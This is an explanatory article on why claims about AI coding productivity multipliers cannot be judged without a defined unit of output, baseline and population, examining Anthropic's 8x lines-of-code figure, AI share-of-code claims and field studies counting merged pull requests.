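# Why AI coding productivity multipliers are hard to evaluate without a defined unit of output

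## What a productivity multiplier compares, and what can be counted as output

Companies that pay for AI coding tools want to know how much more their engineers get done with them, and the answer is usually a multiplier such as 1.2x, 2x or 10x. *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* (Shore, 2026) describes a chief information officer with 170 people who had measured a 2.1x increase in productivity from AI. Because the figure has no unit, it could mean about twice the lines of code, twice the finished features or twice the revenue, which are very different achievements.

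Productivity itself has a settled definition. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook, compares the quantity of goods and services with the quantity of inputs that went into them, and the OECD uses the same ratio. A multiplier divides one such figure by another:

multiplier = (output ÷ input, with AI) ÷ (output ÷ input, without AI)

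A multiplier of 2x means that productivity doubled, or rose by 100%, and 1x means that nothing changed. Some widely quoted figures are not multipliers. For example, the share of a company's new code that AI writes compares AI's lines with all the new lines, and it could be 75% whether the engineers were getting twice as much done or half as much. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of claims from 2022 to 2026, found that the largest claims described the volume of output or AI's share of it, not the value that developers delivered per unit of time.

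### Four things to know about a multiplier

Nobody can check a productivity multiplier without knowing the unit of output, the input, the baseline, and the people and period it covers. The unit of output, which is the numerator of the ratio, causes the most trouble because software output can be counted in so many ways, but the other three can change the result just as much.

A productivity multiplier depends on which inputs are counted. The Bureau's explainer *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two hypothetical firms that each dig a mile of trench a day. Alice's firm uses ten people with shovels, and Bob's uses two people and an excavator. Per worker, Bob's firm is five times as productive. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two firms are equally productive when that cost is included. Bob's multiplier over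 Alice is therefore 5x for labor productivity (output per hour of work) and 1x for total factor productivity (output per unit of labor, equipment and other inputs combined).

A software team's output per dollar depends partly on its bill for tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. The heaviest users in the organization that Shore describes each spent $21,000 a month on them. Suppose an engineer costs an employer $20,000 a month. Adding that token bill makes the engineer 2.05 times as expensive, so if the engineer also gets 2.1 times as much done, output per dollar rises by only about 2%. The per-dollar figure would also change if AI companies changed their prices, even if the work stayed the same. These companies sell at a discount to win customers, and one engineering leader told Shore that each team member was using thousands of dollars of tokens on a $200 subscription.

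Even "per engineer" needs a definition. A company can divide by everyone on the engineering payroll or by active contributors, the people who submitted at least one change in the period. If product managers start using AI to submit small changes, the number of active contributors rises, and output per contributor can fall while the company's total goes up. Dividing by people also hides overtime, because a team that works longer hours finishes more per engineer but perhaps no more per hour.

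The baseline is whatever the AI-assisted figure is compared with: an earlier period, a group without AI, or an imagined case, such as an engineer's guess at how long the job would have taken by hand. The teaching text *Defining Productivity* describes a manager who announces a 20% gain because the team finished more work each week after adopting an AI assistant. The team may also have gained new members in those weeks, or changed how it planned its work, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the tool. Sometimes the baseline is not what a reader would assume. The largest loosely defined multiplier that Michels and colleagues could document, a programmer's report of roughly fivefold output, compared one AI coding tool with another rather than with working without AI.

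A multiplier also depends on whose work was measured and over what period. Two of the best-known results in that review come from 95 developers who wrote a small web server in about two hours and from 4,867 developers at three organizations over a span of weeks. Readers often take both as estimates of AI's effect on developers in general. The period matters because added work can appear later than the gains. Shore models a team whose output doubles when it adopts AI, while the work of keeping existing code running also doubles. In the model, the gain is gone after five months and a lasting loss follows. An evaluator would therefore report a large success after one quarter but a failure a year later.

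### From a line of code to revenue

A change to a program starts as lines of text in one or more files. The programmer or agent saves a bundle of related edits as a commit. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to change the shared program. A colleague reviews the proposal and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, the team merges it into the program. From time to time, the team packages the merged changes into a release, a numbered version for users. Users then adopt or ignore the new features, and some of those users pay for the program.

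Every stage of development produces something that can be counted, such as lines, files, commits, pull requests opened or merged, reviews, releases, active users or dollars, but much of the work leaves nothing to count. *Defining Productivity* cites a field study that followed 20 developers for two weeks and found that coding took up about a quarter of the working day, with much of the rest going to meetings, email and coordination. The sample is small and the study predates today's tools. But if coding does take a quarter of the day, a developer whom AI made twice as fast at coding and no faster at anything else would do the whole job only 1.14 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the figure would be 1.33.

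The multiplier can depend on which stage people count, because no fixed exchange rate links lines, pull requests and features. If every pull request had 100 lines and every feature took ten pull requests, each count would give the same multiplier. In practice, items of the same kind differ widely in size and value. A ten-line fix that stops a payment system from losing orders can be worth more than a thousand-line feature that nobody opens. Shore points out that a pull request can hold ten lines or ten thousand, depending on what its author chooses.

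Government statisticians face a similar problem, since a national economy produces both haircuts and steel. They solve it with prices, adding up what the goods and services sold for and correcting for inflation. Even with prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics works with four definitions of output, from total sales to value added, which is sales minus the energy, materials and services that went into them. Merged pull requests and lines of code have no price, so a company that wants to add its code changes together has to find a substitute, such as function points, a constructed unit for scoring a program by what it does for its users.

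The ratio of output at one stage to output at the next also changes when a team adopts AI. In open projects that had not used AI coding tools before, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates that coding agents raised commits by 36% and lines added by 77%, which is roughly 30% more lines per commit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output, and that code review was the bottleneck where firms used agents.

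### One quarter, four multipliers

An invented example shows how much the counts can differ. A team of ten engineers works the same hours in two successive quarters, the first without AI and the second with it.

| Unit of output | Quarter without AI | Quarter with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6x |
| Merged pull requests | 100 | 200 | 2x |
| Features | 10 | 13 | 1.3x |
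| Revenue | $1 million | $1 million | 1x |

All four multipliers are correct, so an executive who claims 6x and a skeptic who claims 1x could agree about everything that happened that quarter.

The multipliers in the rows differ because the average pull request and the average feature both got larger. The average pull request grew from 100 lines to 300, so doubling the number of pull requests multiplied the number of lines by six (2 × 3 = 6). The average feature grew from ten pull requests to about 15.4, so producing 1.3 times as many features took twice as many pull requests (1.3 × 1.54 ≈ 2). In general, the multiplier in a small unit equals the multiplier in a larger unit times the factor by which the number of small units per large unit grew. Anyone who uses lines to make a claim about features assumes that the number of lines per feature did not change.

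The table doesn't show why the rates moved. The extra lines may be tests that the team had never found time to write, which would make the program safer, but they could just as easily be three near-copies of the same function. Revenue better reflects what the business wants, but it depends less directly on the engineers' work. Customers may take a year to respond to a new feature, and a price cut or a lost contract can outweigh the effect of all thirteen features. The 1x in the bottom row is therefore weak evidence that the extra features were worthless.

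The other parts of the claim can also change the multiplier. If AI added 30% to the team's costs, features per dollar did not change, and 1.3x becomes 1x. If a similar team without AI went from ten features to twelve over the same two quarters, perhaps because the work was easier, most of the gain came from something other than AI, and 1.3x falls to about 1.08x.

### An older dispute

Programmers were arguing about such counts long before AI. In the early 1980s Apple measured its programmers by lines of code per day. *Defining Productivity* recounts that Bill Atkinson, who wrote the company's QuickDraw graphics library, once turned in a timesheet showing −2,000 lines. He had replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter algorithm that ran faster, so Apple's measure counted an improvement as negative productivity.

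The most influential modern answer is to stop looking for one unit. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues (2021), in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, argued that productivity has five dimensions, whose initials give the framework its name:

- satisfaction and well-being, including whether developers are burning out
- performance, meaning outcomes such as reliable code and features that customers use
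- activity, the counts of commits, pull requests, reviews and the like
- communication and collaboration, for instance how good the reviews are and how quickly the team integrates new work
- efficiency and flow, such as how long work sits waiting and how often people interrupt it

"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" advises teams to measure at least three dimensions of productivity and to include at least one survey question. A team that already tracks commits learns little by adding pull requests, since both measure activity. The paper also warns against judging anyone's productivity by activity counts alone, because activity doesn't convert into value at a fixed rate. A developer who writes a lot of code may be writing bad code, good code may be of no use to customers, and features that delight customers may still not help the business.

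SPACE supplies no weights for combining its five dimensions, so it cannot produce a multiplier. It can help a reader identify which dimension a claim of 2x measures. This is usually activity, and the other four are left unmeasured. Results can differ a good deal between dimensions. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Some 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. Although both answers were developers' own impressions of the same tool, their correlation across individuals was only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

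The other standard objection to counting is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Marilyn Strathern's better-known 1997 version, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in *Goodhart's Law*, is that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target. If a company rewards engineers for merged pull requests, they have a reason to split one change into five.

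A measure of output can stop tracking the goal even when nobody games it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, lists four ways this can happen, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Deliberate gaming is the adversarial kind. In the regressional kind, the measure never matched the goal perfectly, so picking the team with the most lines of code partly means picking the wordiest team. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal used to rise together, but the measure didn't produce the goal, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In the extremal kind, someone pushes the measure far beyond the range in which anyone had observed the match. For example, a company that had always seen between 8,000 and 12,000 lines a quarter has no experience with which to interpret 60,000.

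### When the counted thing becomes cheap

AI causes these failures without any change in people's motives, because it reduces the work needed to produce what companies count. A line of code was never valuable in itself, but writing it used to take an engineer's time, and engineers mostly spent their limited time on changes that seemed worth the effort. The number of finished changes was therefore a rough indicator of value. Shore, who advises against measuring pull requests at all, acknowledges that they used to reflect a certain pace of development, because engineers tend to make pull requests of a consistent and logical kind.

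Suppose a change that once took a day now takes ten minutes. People will make changes for much weaker reasons. They tidy up names, build a small tool for one afternoon's use, or try a third version of a screen. These changes have some value, but most wouldn't have justified a day's work. The number of merged changes can therefore double while the total value grows by much less. The number of lines can grow even faster, since an agent often writes more of them for the same job. One engineer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study based on interviews with 20 people who develop coding agents, complained of agents that pile new conditions onto old blocks of code and keep creating more small utilities. Another had found the same thousand lines in two places, next to an unused function.

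Code review, a second filter, has also weakened. An interviewee said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, which nobody can really read, and that "people have started to give up." At one organization in the study, AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold rise in the yearly rate. The engineer who reported this had no way of converting the lines into a sum of money, but still watched the number as a warning sign, "like a canary in a coal mine," rather than as a target.

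Companies have gone back to counting lines of code and pull requests. On a 2026 panel of SPACE's six co-authors, Jenna Butler said these measures were "newly resurfacing", according to Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*, an account by co-author Brian Houck. Chandra Maddila added that one developer with a swarm of agents can now generate a huge number of pull requests, and that the count is almost no guide to their quality or effect.

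Counting output at a later stage helps only in part. A feature is harder to pad than a line of code, but AI makes features easier to produce too, and Shore warns that a team that ships poorly thought-out ones "just because we can" may make its product worse. Earlier counts can still be useful, since Shore's doubt about pull requests concerns teams without rigorous oversight. A team that reviews each change as closely as before, and rejects as much padding, could still learn something by comparing this year's merged pull requests with last year's. It would have to show that a pull request still contains about the same amount and kind of work, which would be hard in the invented quarter, where the average pull request tripled in size.

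## Company claims counted in lines of code

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, an essay arguing that AI already speeds up the development of AI.

Announcements like this one resemble medical case reports, which describe one patient, often a striking one, with no untreated patient for comparison. Anthropic, which sells Claude, likewise described one company and had no comparison group of engineers working without Claude. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, linked the announcement to Anthropic's coming stock-market listing, but saw no reason to doubt that its programmers were writing a lot more code. The disagreement is over the value of the extra lines.

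### How Anthropic got to 8x

Anthropic measures output as lines of code merged into its codebase per engineer per day. This figure stayed level from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to paste in, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts it at 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic could therefore have announced 2.5x at the end of December and 8x six months later, using the same unit and baseline.

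Anthropic's essay gives more than one baseline for the 8x. The introduction compares today's engineers with those of 2021–2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Using 2021–2024 instead of 2024 would make little difference, because the main text describes the count as flat over those years. Including 2025 should lower the multiplier, since lines per engineer were already rising by then. If they rose evenly during 2025, from the old level in the first quarter to 2.5 times that level in the last, the 2025 average would be 1.75 times the old level and the five-year average 1.15 times. The 8x would then become about 7x against the five-year average, or 4.6x against 2025 alone.

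The essay refers to engineers, but its chart divides by active contributors. According to Kwa, the chart defines an active contributor as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Someone who merged one small change in July 2025 would therefore still count in June 2026. An influx of occasional contributors would make 8x understate the rise among full-time engineers. If occasional contributors stopped coding and dropped out of the count, 8x would overstate that rise, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis, was more worried about which population the figure describes.

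Anthropic's word "typical" is also misleading, because 8x is a ratio of averages. In a hypothetical group of ten engineers, each used to merge 100 lines a day. Now nine merge 300, and the tenth, who runs many agents, merges 5,300. The average has risen from 100 to 800, which is 8x, but the typical engineer merges 3x as many lines as before.

Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", saying that lines of code measure quantity over quality. It offered no corrected multiplier, although the median respondent in a poll of its research staff guessed about 4x.

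### AI's share of the code

AI companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines across the company. The group thought the share was probably closer to 90% if it counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

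More such figures have since appeared in Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), but they are shares of quite different things.

| When | AI's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | about 50% | merged lines, whole company (Redwood Research's estimate) |
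| Autumn 2025 | probably closer to 90% | all useful code, including single-use scripts (Redwood Research's estimate) |
| Early 2026 | 70–90% | code written with Claude Code's assistance, across teams |
| May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Mid-2026 | 90% or more | all code, including scripts and experiments (leadership's estimate) |
| September 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |
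| October 2026 | about 90% | code of the team that builds Claude Code |

Others tend to repeat the numbers without the definitions. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, used the broadest figure, though the article also gave the 80% figure for merged code.

However well defined, none of these shares is a multiplier. To get one, a reader also has to know how much code people still write themselves:

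multiplier in lines = (lines people write now ÷ lines they wrote before AI) ÷ (1 − AI's share)

If AI writes 80% of a company's lines of code, the multiplier depends on how many lines engineers still type. If they type as many as before, total output is five times what it was. If they type half as many, the multiplier is 2.5x. If they type a fifth as many, it is 1x, and AI has only replaced typing that engineers used to do.

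The same formula gives an odd result for Anthropic's two headline figures. If lines per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024 (8 × 0.2 = 1.6). Engineers are surely not typing more than before they had Claude, and one employee quoted in the essay had written no code by hand for about five months. Based on a footnote to the essay, the extra lines may come from work by Claude that Anthropic's tracking misses, or from files that other software generated automatically, which aren't credited to Claude. Claude's true share may therefore be well above 80%, or generated files may make up much of the remainder. Any such files also count toward the eightfold increase.

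Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value, which raises AI's share but adds little to output. Anthropic's staff may also use Claude more than their work requires, to learn how to use it well and to test the company's product. One reader of the post objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge, and would have been surprised by a multiplier below 4x if 90% of merged code came from AI. Both were guessing, since nobody knows how to convert a share into a speedup. Anthropic's published figures show how loosely the two are related. While 70–90% of its code was coming from work with Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67%. If engineers had kept writing as much code by hand as before, those shares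 would have implied 3.3 to 10 times as many lines.

### Claims from other companies

Other companies' figures usually come with fewer definitions than Anthropic's. The investor Tunguz collected several in 2026 to argue that "we should expect 3x more from each other". Nvidia tripled its committed code across 30,000 developers. Amplitude, a software company, tripled its weekly commits to production. Engineers at Anthropic wrote 2.5 times as much code after adopting Claude Code, and Replit, which makes an AI programming tool, tripled output per engineer while doubling its team.

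The Nvidia and Amplitude figures come from customer stories that Cursor published in February and April 2026. Cursor sells the AI coding tool that both companies were using, so it has little reason to publish stories about customers whose numbers didn't rise.

The four results are all near 3x, but they do not share a unit. Nvidia's figure is for committed code, which may include lines that never reached the finished product. Amplitude's is for commits across the company, so hiring more engineers would raise it. Replit's is for "output", with no unit given. Tunguz warns that a chart of these and other results shows only a rough shape and should not be used as an estimate, but the argument's 3x figure still depends on treating them as measurements of the same thing.

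Nvidia also claims that bug rates stayed flat, but a bug rate needs a defined unit too. If the number of bugs per line stayed the same while the number of lines tripled, users now face three times as many bugs. If the total number of bugs stayed the same, the number of bugs per line fell by two-thirds.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave Anthropic's 2.5x figure on a podcast in July 2026, a month after the company published 8x. Anthropic's own chart had reached 2.5x at the end of 2025, so Cherny may have been quoting an older number or counting from a later starting point.

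### How lines multiply faster than useful work

The simplest reason is that AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. The best direct evidence comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025, which randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Kwa compared the lines added in completed pull requests by the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds. He estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57, though he calls the estimate sketchy. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by 1.83 leaves about 4.4x, and dividing it by the two ends of the interval leaves 6.6x and 3.1x.

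A trial of ten developers is too small to settle the matter. The models they used, from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were more than a year older than the ones behind the 8x figure, and habits on open-source projects may differ from those inside an AI company. The trial also can't distinguish padding from extra work. A developer with AI who adds tests or handles a few more unusual cases will use more lines on the task, and some of those lines will be useful.

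Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the 8x by more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, when lines per engineer stood at 2.5 times the old level, so that figure should already include much of the verbosity. Anecdotes suggest to Kwa that the newest models are not much wordier than their predecessors, so the later climb from 2.5x to 8x, a further factor of 3.2, should have other causes. By a rough calculation, the extra verbosity explains a factor of only about 1.2 if AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy as a person's and AI's share of the code rose from 50% to 80%. But Kwa also points out that engineers who produce code very fast may have no time to read it, and unread code can become even wordier. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

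Generated files can inflate the line count without any change in how people or models write code. Many projects keep a file that lists the exact version of every outside library they use, and a single command can rewrite thousands of lines of it. Some tools generate modules from a short description of a database. A careful count excludes such files, and if a company starts or stops excluding them, its multiplier will change abruptly.

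Tests, the small programs that check whether the main program works, are a harder case. Engineers have always tended to skimp on them. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, they named testing and documentation among the useful but tedious jobs that Claude now did for them. The added tests have value, but they don't change what a user sees in the program.

Much of the new code exists only because AI made it easy to write. In the same survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This included interactive dashboards, exploratory work and small repairs to badly organized code. Kwa describes similar projects at METR, including a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of one project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa calls this kind of work "barely useful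 code".

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had done it. Line counts can also understate work like this, since 800 small fixes can easily add up to fewer lines than one generated file.

Rush suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that roughly half the code might have very little value. These effects multiply, so together they would reduce 8x to something like 2.5x. Both inputs are guesses, though neither is extreme.

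Line counts also depend on how a company treats deleted code. An engineer at the software company mabl (2026) described how colleagues used AI agents to remove Bootstrap, an old framework that the company had wanted to drop for years. Other work had always taken priority over clearing out dead code, but now it took an afternoon. The engineer began opening proposed changes "hoping they're mostly red", the color that marks deleted lines. If such a change deletes 2,000 lines and adds 300, a company that counts only added lines records 300, one that subtracts deletions records −1,700, and one that counts both additions and deletions records 2,300. A company that publishes a multiplier should therefore state which method it uses.

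DeLong tells another old story, probably apocryphal, that illustrates the same point as Bill Atkinson's timesheet. In it, IBM claims to have contributed more to a joint project with Microsoft because its teams wrote more lines of code, and Microsoft replies that it is prouder of the code it simplified or threw away. DeLong sides with Microsoft, arguing that a longer program that does nothing more is more fragile and has more errors.

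Industry-wide counts are growing too fast to be a plausible measure of productivity. Anthropic's essay mentions that GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, received about one billion commits in all of 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. Some of this growth comes from new users, and commits are not lines, but few people would say the world is producing 14 times as much useful software as it did a year earlier.

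### The case for counting lines anyway

Lines of code are easy to count because the system that stores a company's code already records every change, with its author and date. The count includes everyone who contributes, not only those who reply to a survey, and it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how much faster they have become. Redwood Research had doubts about the share of code, but thought that a version restricted to merged lines had some predictive value and was worth tracking because it was easier to measure than the speedup itself.

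Before AI agents arrived, Anthropic's lines of code per engineer stayed flat for four years while the company hired people and released several generations of models. If the count had varied by a factor of two in those years, the 8x figure would be much less impressive. It stayed flat, so chance or slow drift can't plausibly explain the jump in 2025, and the timing fits the arrival of Claude Code. But the flat years don't show that a line still represents the same amount of work, because people had to write nearly all of the code themselves then.

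Anthropic also says that it does not reward people for how many lines they write. This removes the most obvious motive for padding, but verbose code and low-effort side projects can still raise the count. Kwa adds that writing code with AI is often more fun than writing it by hand used to be, which could lead people to spend more time on it than the results justify.

Anthropic reports that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though not all staff agreed. If they are right, the quality of the average line has not fallen much, but even well-written code can be part of a tool that nobody needed.

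Some direct evidence suggests that lines of code still track work. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from records of coding sessions, how many minutes of work each day's tasks represented. For one member of its technical staff over one month, the number of lines committed (additions plus deletions) explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in those minutes. Adding the number of issues the person had dealt with improved this by only 1.4 percentage points. More than half of the variation had other sources, since some lines are harder to write than others and people also write code that they never commit. The result covers one person, and the estimates of minutes could be off by a factor of two or three.

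A line count is better evidence that something changed than of how much it changed. Anthropic's count is fairly strong evidence that the way its engineers work changed sharply in 2025 and again in 2026. Estimating the value of an 8x increase in lines of code requires an economic model, and Kwa's model puts the gain for a researcher at about 2.5x.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how quickly the company's models were improving, rather than counting lines of code. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it found that the models were getting better at well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when the team included models from other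 companies. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 2x estimate does not refute the 8x figure, because better models also depend on computing power and research ideas, which more code does not automatically supply.

Anthropic has since suggested other measures for the public to watch that do not include lines of code per engineer. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

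## Field studies counted in merged pull requests

Researchers who study AI coding tools inside companies usually count merged pull requests. A pull request is merged only when someone accepts it into the codebase, so the count should exclude work that nobody wanted. Unlike a line count, it also doesn't rise just because the code is wordier.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, describe a pull request as a unit of work for software developers. The amount of work in a pull request varies between companies, but Cui and colleagues expect each company's habits to keep it fairly stable over time. The unit works only if someone actually reviews each pull request and the usual size doesn't drift. Both conditions were easier to assume in 2022 and 2023, when the companies in the paper ran their experiments and people still wrote most code by hand.

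Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time completed code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool finished about 26% more pull requests a week. The 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result, 27%, was precise enough to rule out zero on its own. Microsoft and Accenture also recorded other activity, and their pooled data showed an estimated 14% more commits and 38% more builds (attempts to turn code into a program that runs). The extra builds may have come from developers accepting suggestions and then building the program to see whether they worked. The multiplier therefore depended on the unit even with random assignment, ranging from 1.14x for commits to 1.38x for builds.

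Those trials are dated because they tested autocomplete rather than agents. Microsoft's more recent evidence comes from early 2026, when it offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that engineers who adopted one merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Unlike in the early trials, these engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years, so the 24% is a gain on top of any from Copilot.

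### An order to double merged pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its research and development staff a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used the company's records on the condition that they not name it. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limiting seats or tokens, and many of its code repositories were new, so the researchers treat its results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

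The company reached its target in the tenth month. The size of the gain depends on who is counted in the denominator and what else the calculation adjusts for.

| Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, counting months with none | 2.31x |
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09x |
| Change within each developer, allowing for one company-wide shift when the target was set | 1.72x |
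| Change within each developer, allowing for a company-wide shift every month | 1.46x |

The 2.31x figure uses the measure in the email and includes months when an engineer produced nothing. Such months were more common before the target than in April 2026, so including them raises the multiplier. The 2.09x figure excludes them and counts all pull requests written, merged or not, which rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Both figures are simple before-and-after comparisons.

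To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each developer's output after the first recorded use of an AI tool with the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The colleagues' change served as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The 1.72x estimate allows for a single shift in everyone's output at the date of the target. The 1.46x estimate, which they prefer, allows for a new shift every month, and so removes the effect of holidays, deadlines and pressure from management.

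The monthly allowance may remove some of AI's effect. If a better model or an AI reviewer helped every developer in the same month, the calculation attributes that help to the month instead of to AI. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5x, if none of the shared increase came from AI, and 2.09x, if all of it did. Their data do not support a narrower range.

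Other methods give even smaller estimates. The 1.72x and 1.46x figures come from a model in which the gain grows as a developer uses AI more. He and colleagues also estimated adoption as a single step, which gave a gain of about 42%, or 22% with the monthly allowance. When they re-estimated that step with two methods that compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet, the gains were 18% and 14%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Both methods are weak here because almost everyone had adopted by early 2026, which left few people for comparison. Some of those people had also used AI, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use had written at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI's.

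The gain also varied widely around the average. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with accumulated use. By the ninth month, developers in the top quarter for AI use were producing about three times as much as before, while light users had gained nothing. The heavy users may have been people who were about to have a productive year anyway, since He and colleagues grouped developers by how much they ended up using the tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older repositories was too imprecise to rule out no gain. Two teams at this company could therefore have accurately reported quite different multipliers.

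### Checks for gaming

Everyone at the company knew which number had to double, so Goodhart's law would lead one to expect engineers to split their changes into smaller pull requests, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of files and commits per pull request hardly changed. The timing is also evidence against gaming, because a response to pressure should have appeared soon after the email and among all developers. Output rose only slightly then and mostly followed each developer's own use of AI.

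The longer pull requests may not contain more work. In METR's trial, developers with AI used an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, so wordier code alone could explain why the median pull request at this company grew by a factor of 1.74. Wordiness could also hide some splitting, since an engineer who cut a job in half and used twice as many lines would produce pull requests of the usual length. The number of files per pull request stayed steady, which is harder to reconcile with splitting and is probably the best evidence that engineers weren't doing it.

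Engineers could also have met the target with easy work, such as updating outside libraries. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by their titles and the names of their branches (the separate copies of the code where engineers prepare changes). At the level of AI use in April 2026, they estimate that developers wrote 2.1 times as many pull requests for features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall. Maintenance grew at about the overall rate. But a third of the pull requests fitted no category, and AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, so some of the apparent growth may come from better labeling. More bug fixes can also mean more bugs. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

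Longer hours explain part of the gain. The average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He et al. calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase. This is an upper limit because they inferred working time from timestamps, and every additional pull request creates one.

Together, the checks make it unlikely that engineers simply manufactured pull requests, but they don't establish what the additional ones were worth. A team acting in good faith can build a feature nobody needs, using normal-sized pull requests during office hours, and still pass every check.

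Pull request size has also changed at companies tracked by DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The median grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. Cui and colleagues' assumption that a company's pull requests stay about the same size was reasonable for a trial of an autocomplete tool lasting a few months, but anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 has to check it.

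### What a merge certifies

At the company that set the doubling target, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the company had more developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

The company coped mainly by having AI tools review code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. They left a written comment on about 39% of pull requests before the change and about 21% after it. The share of pull requests approved without any comment stayed at around half.

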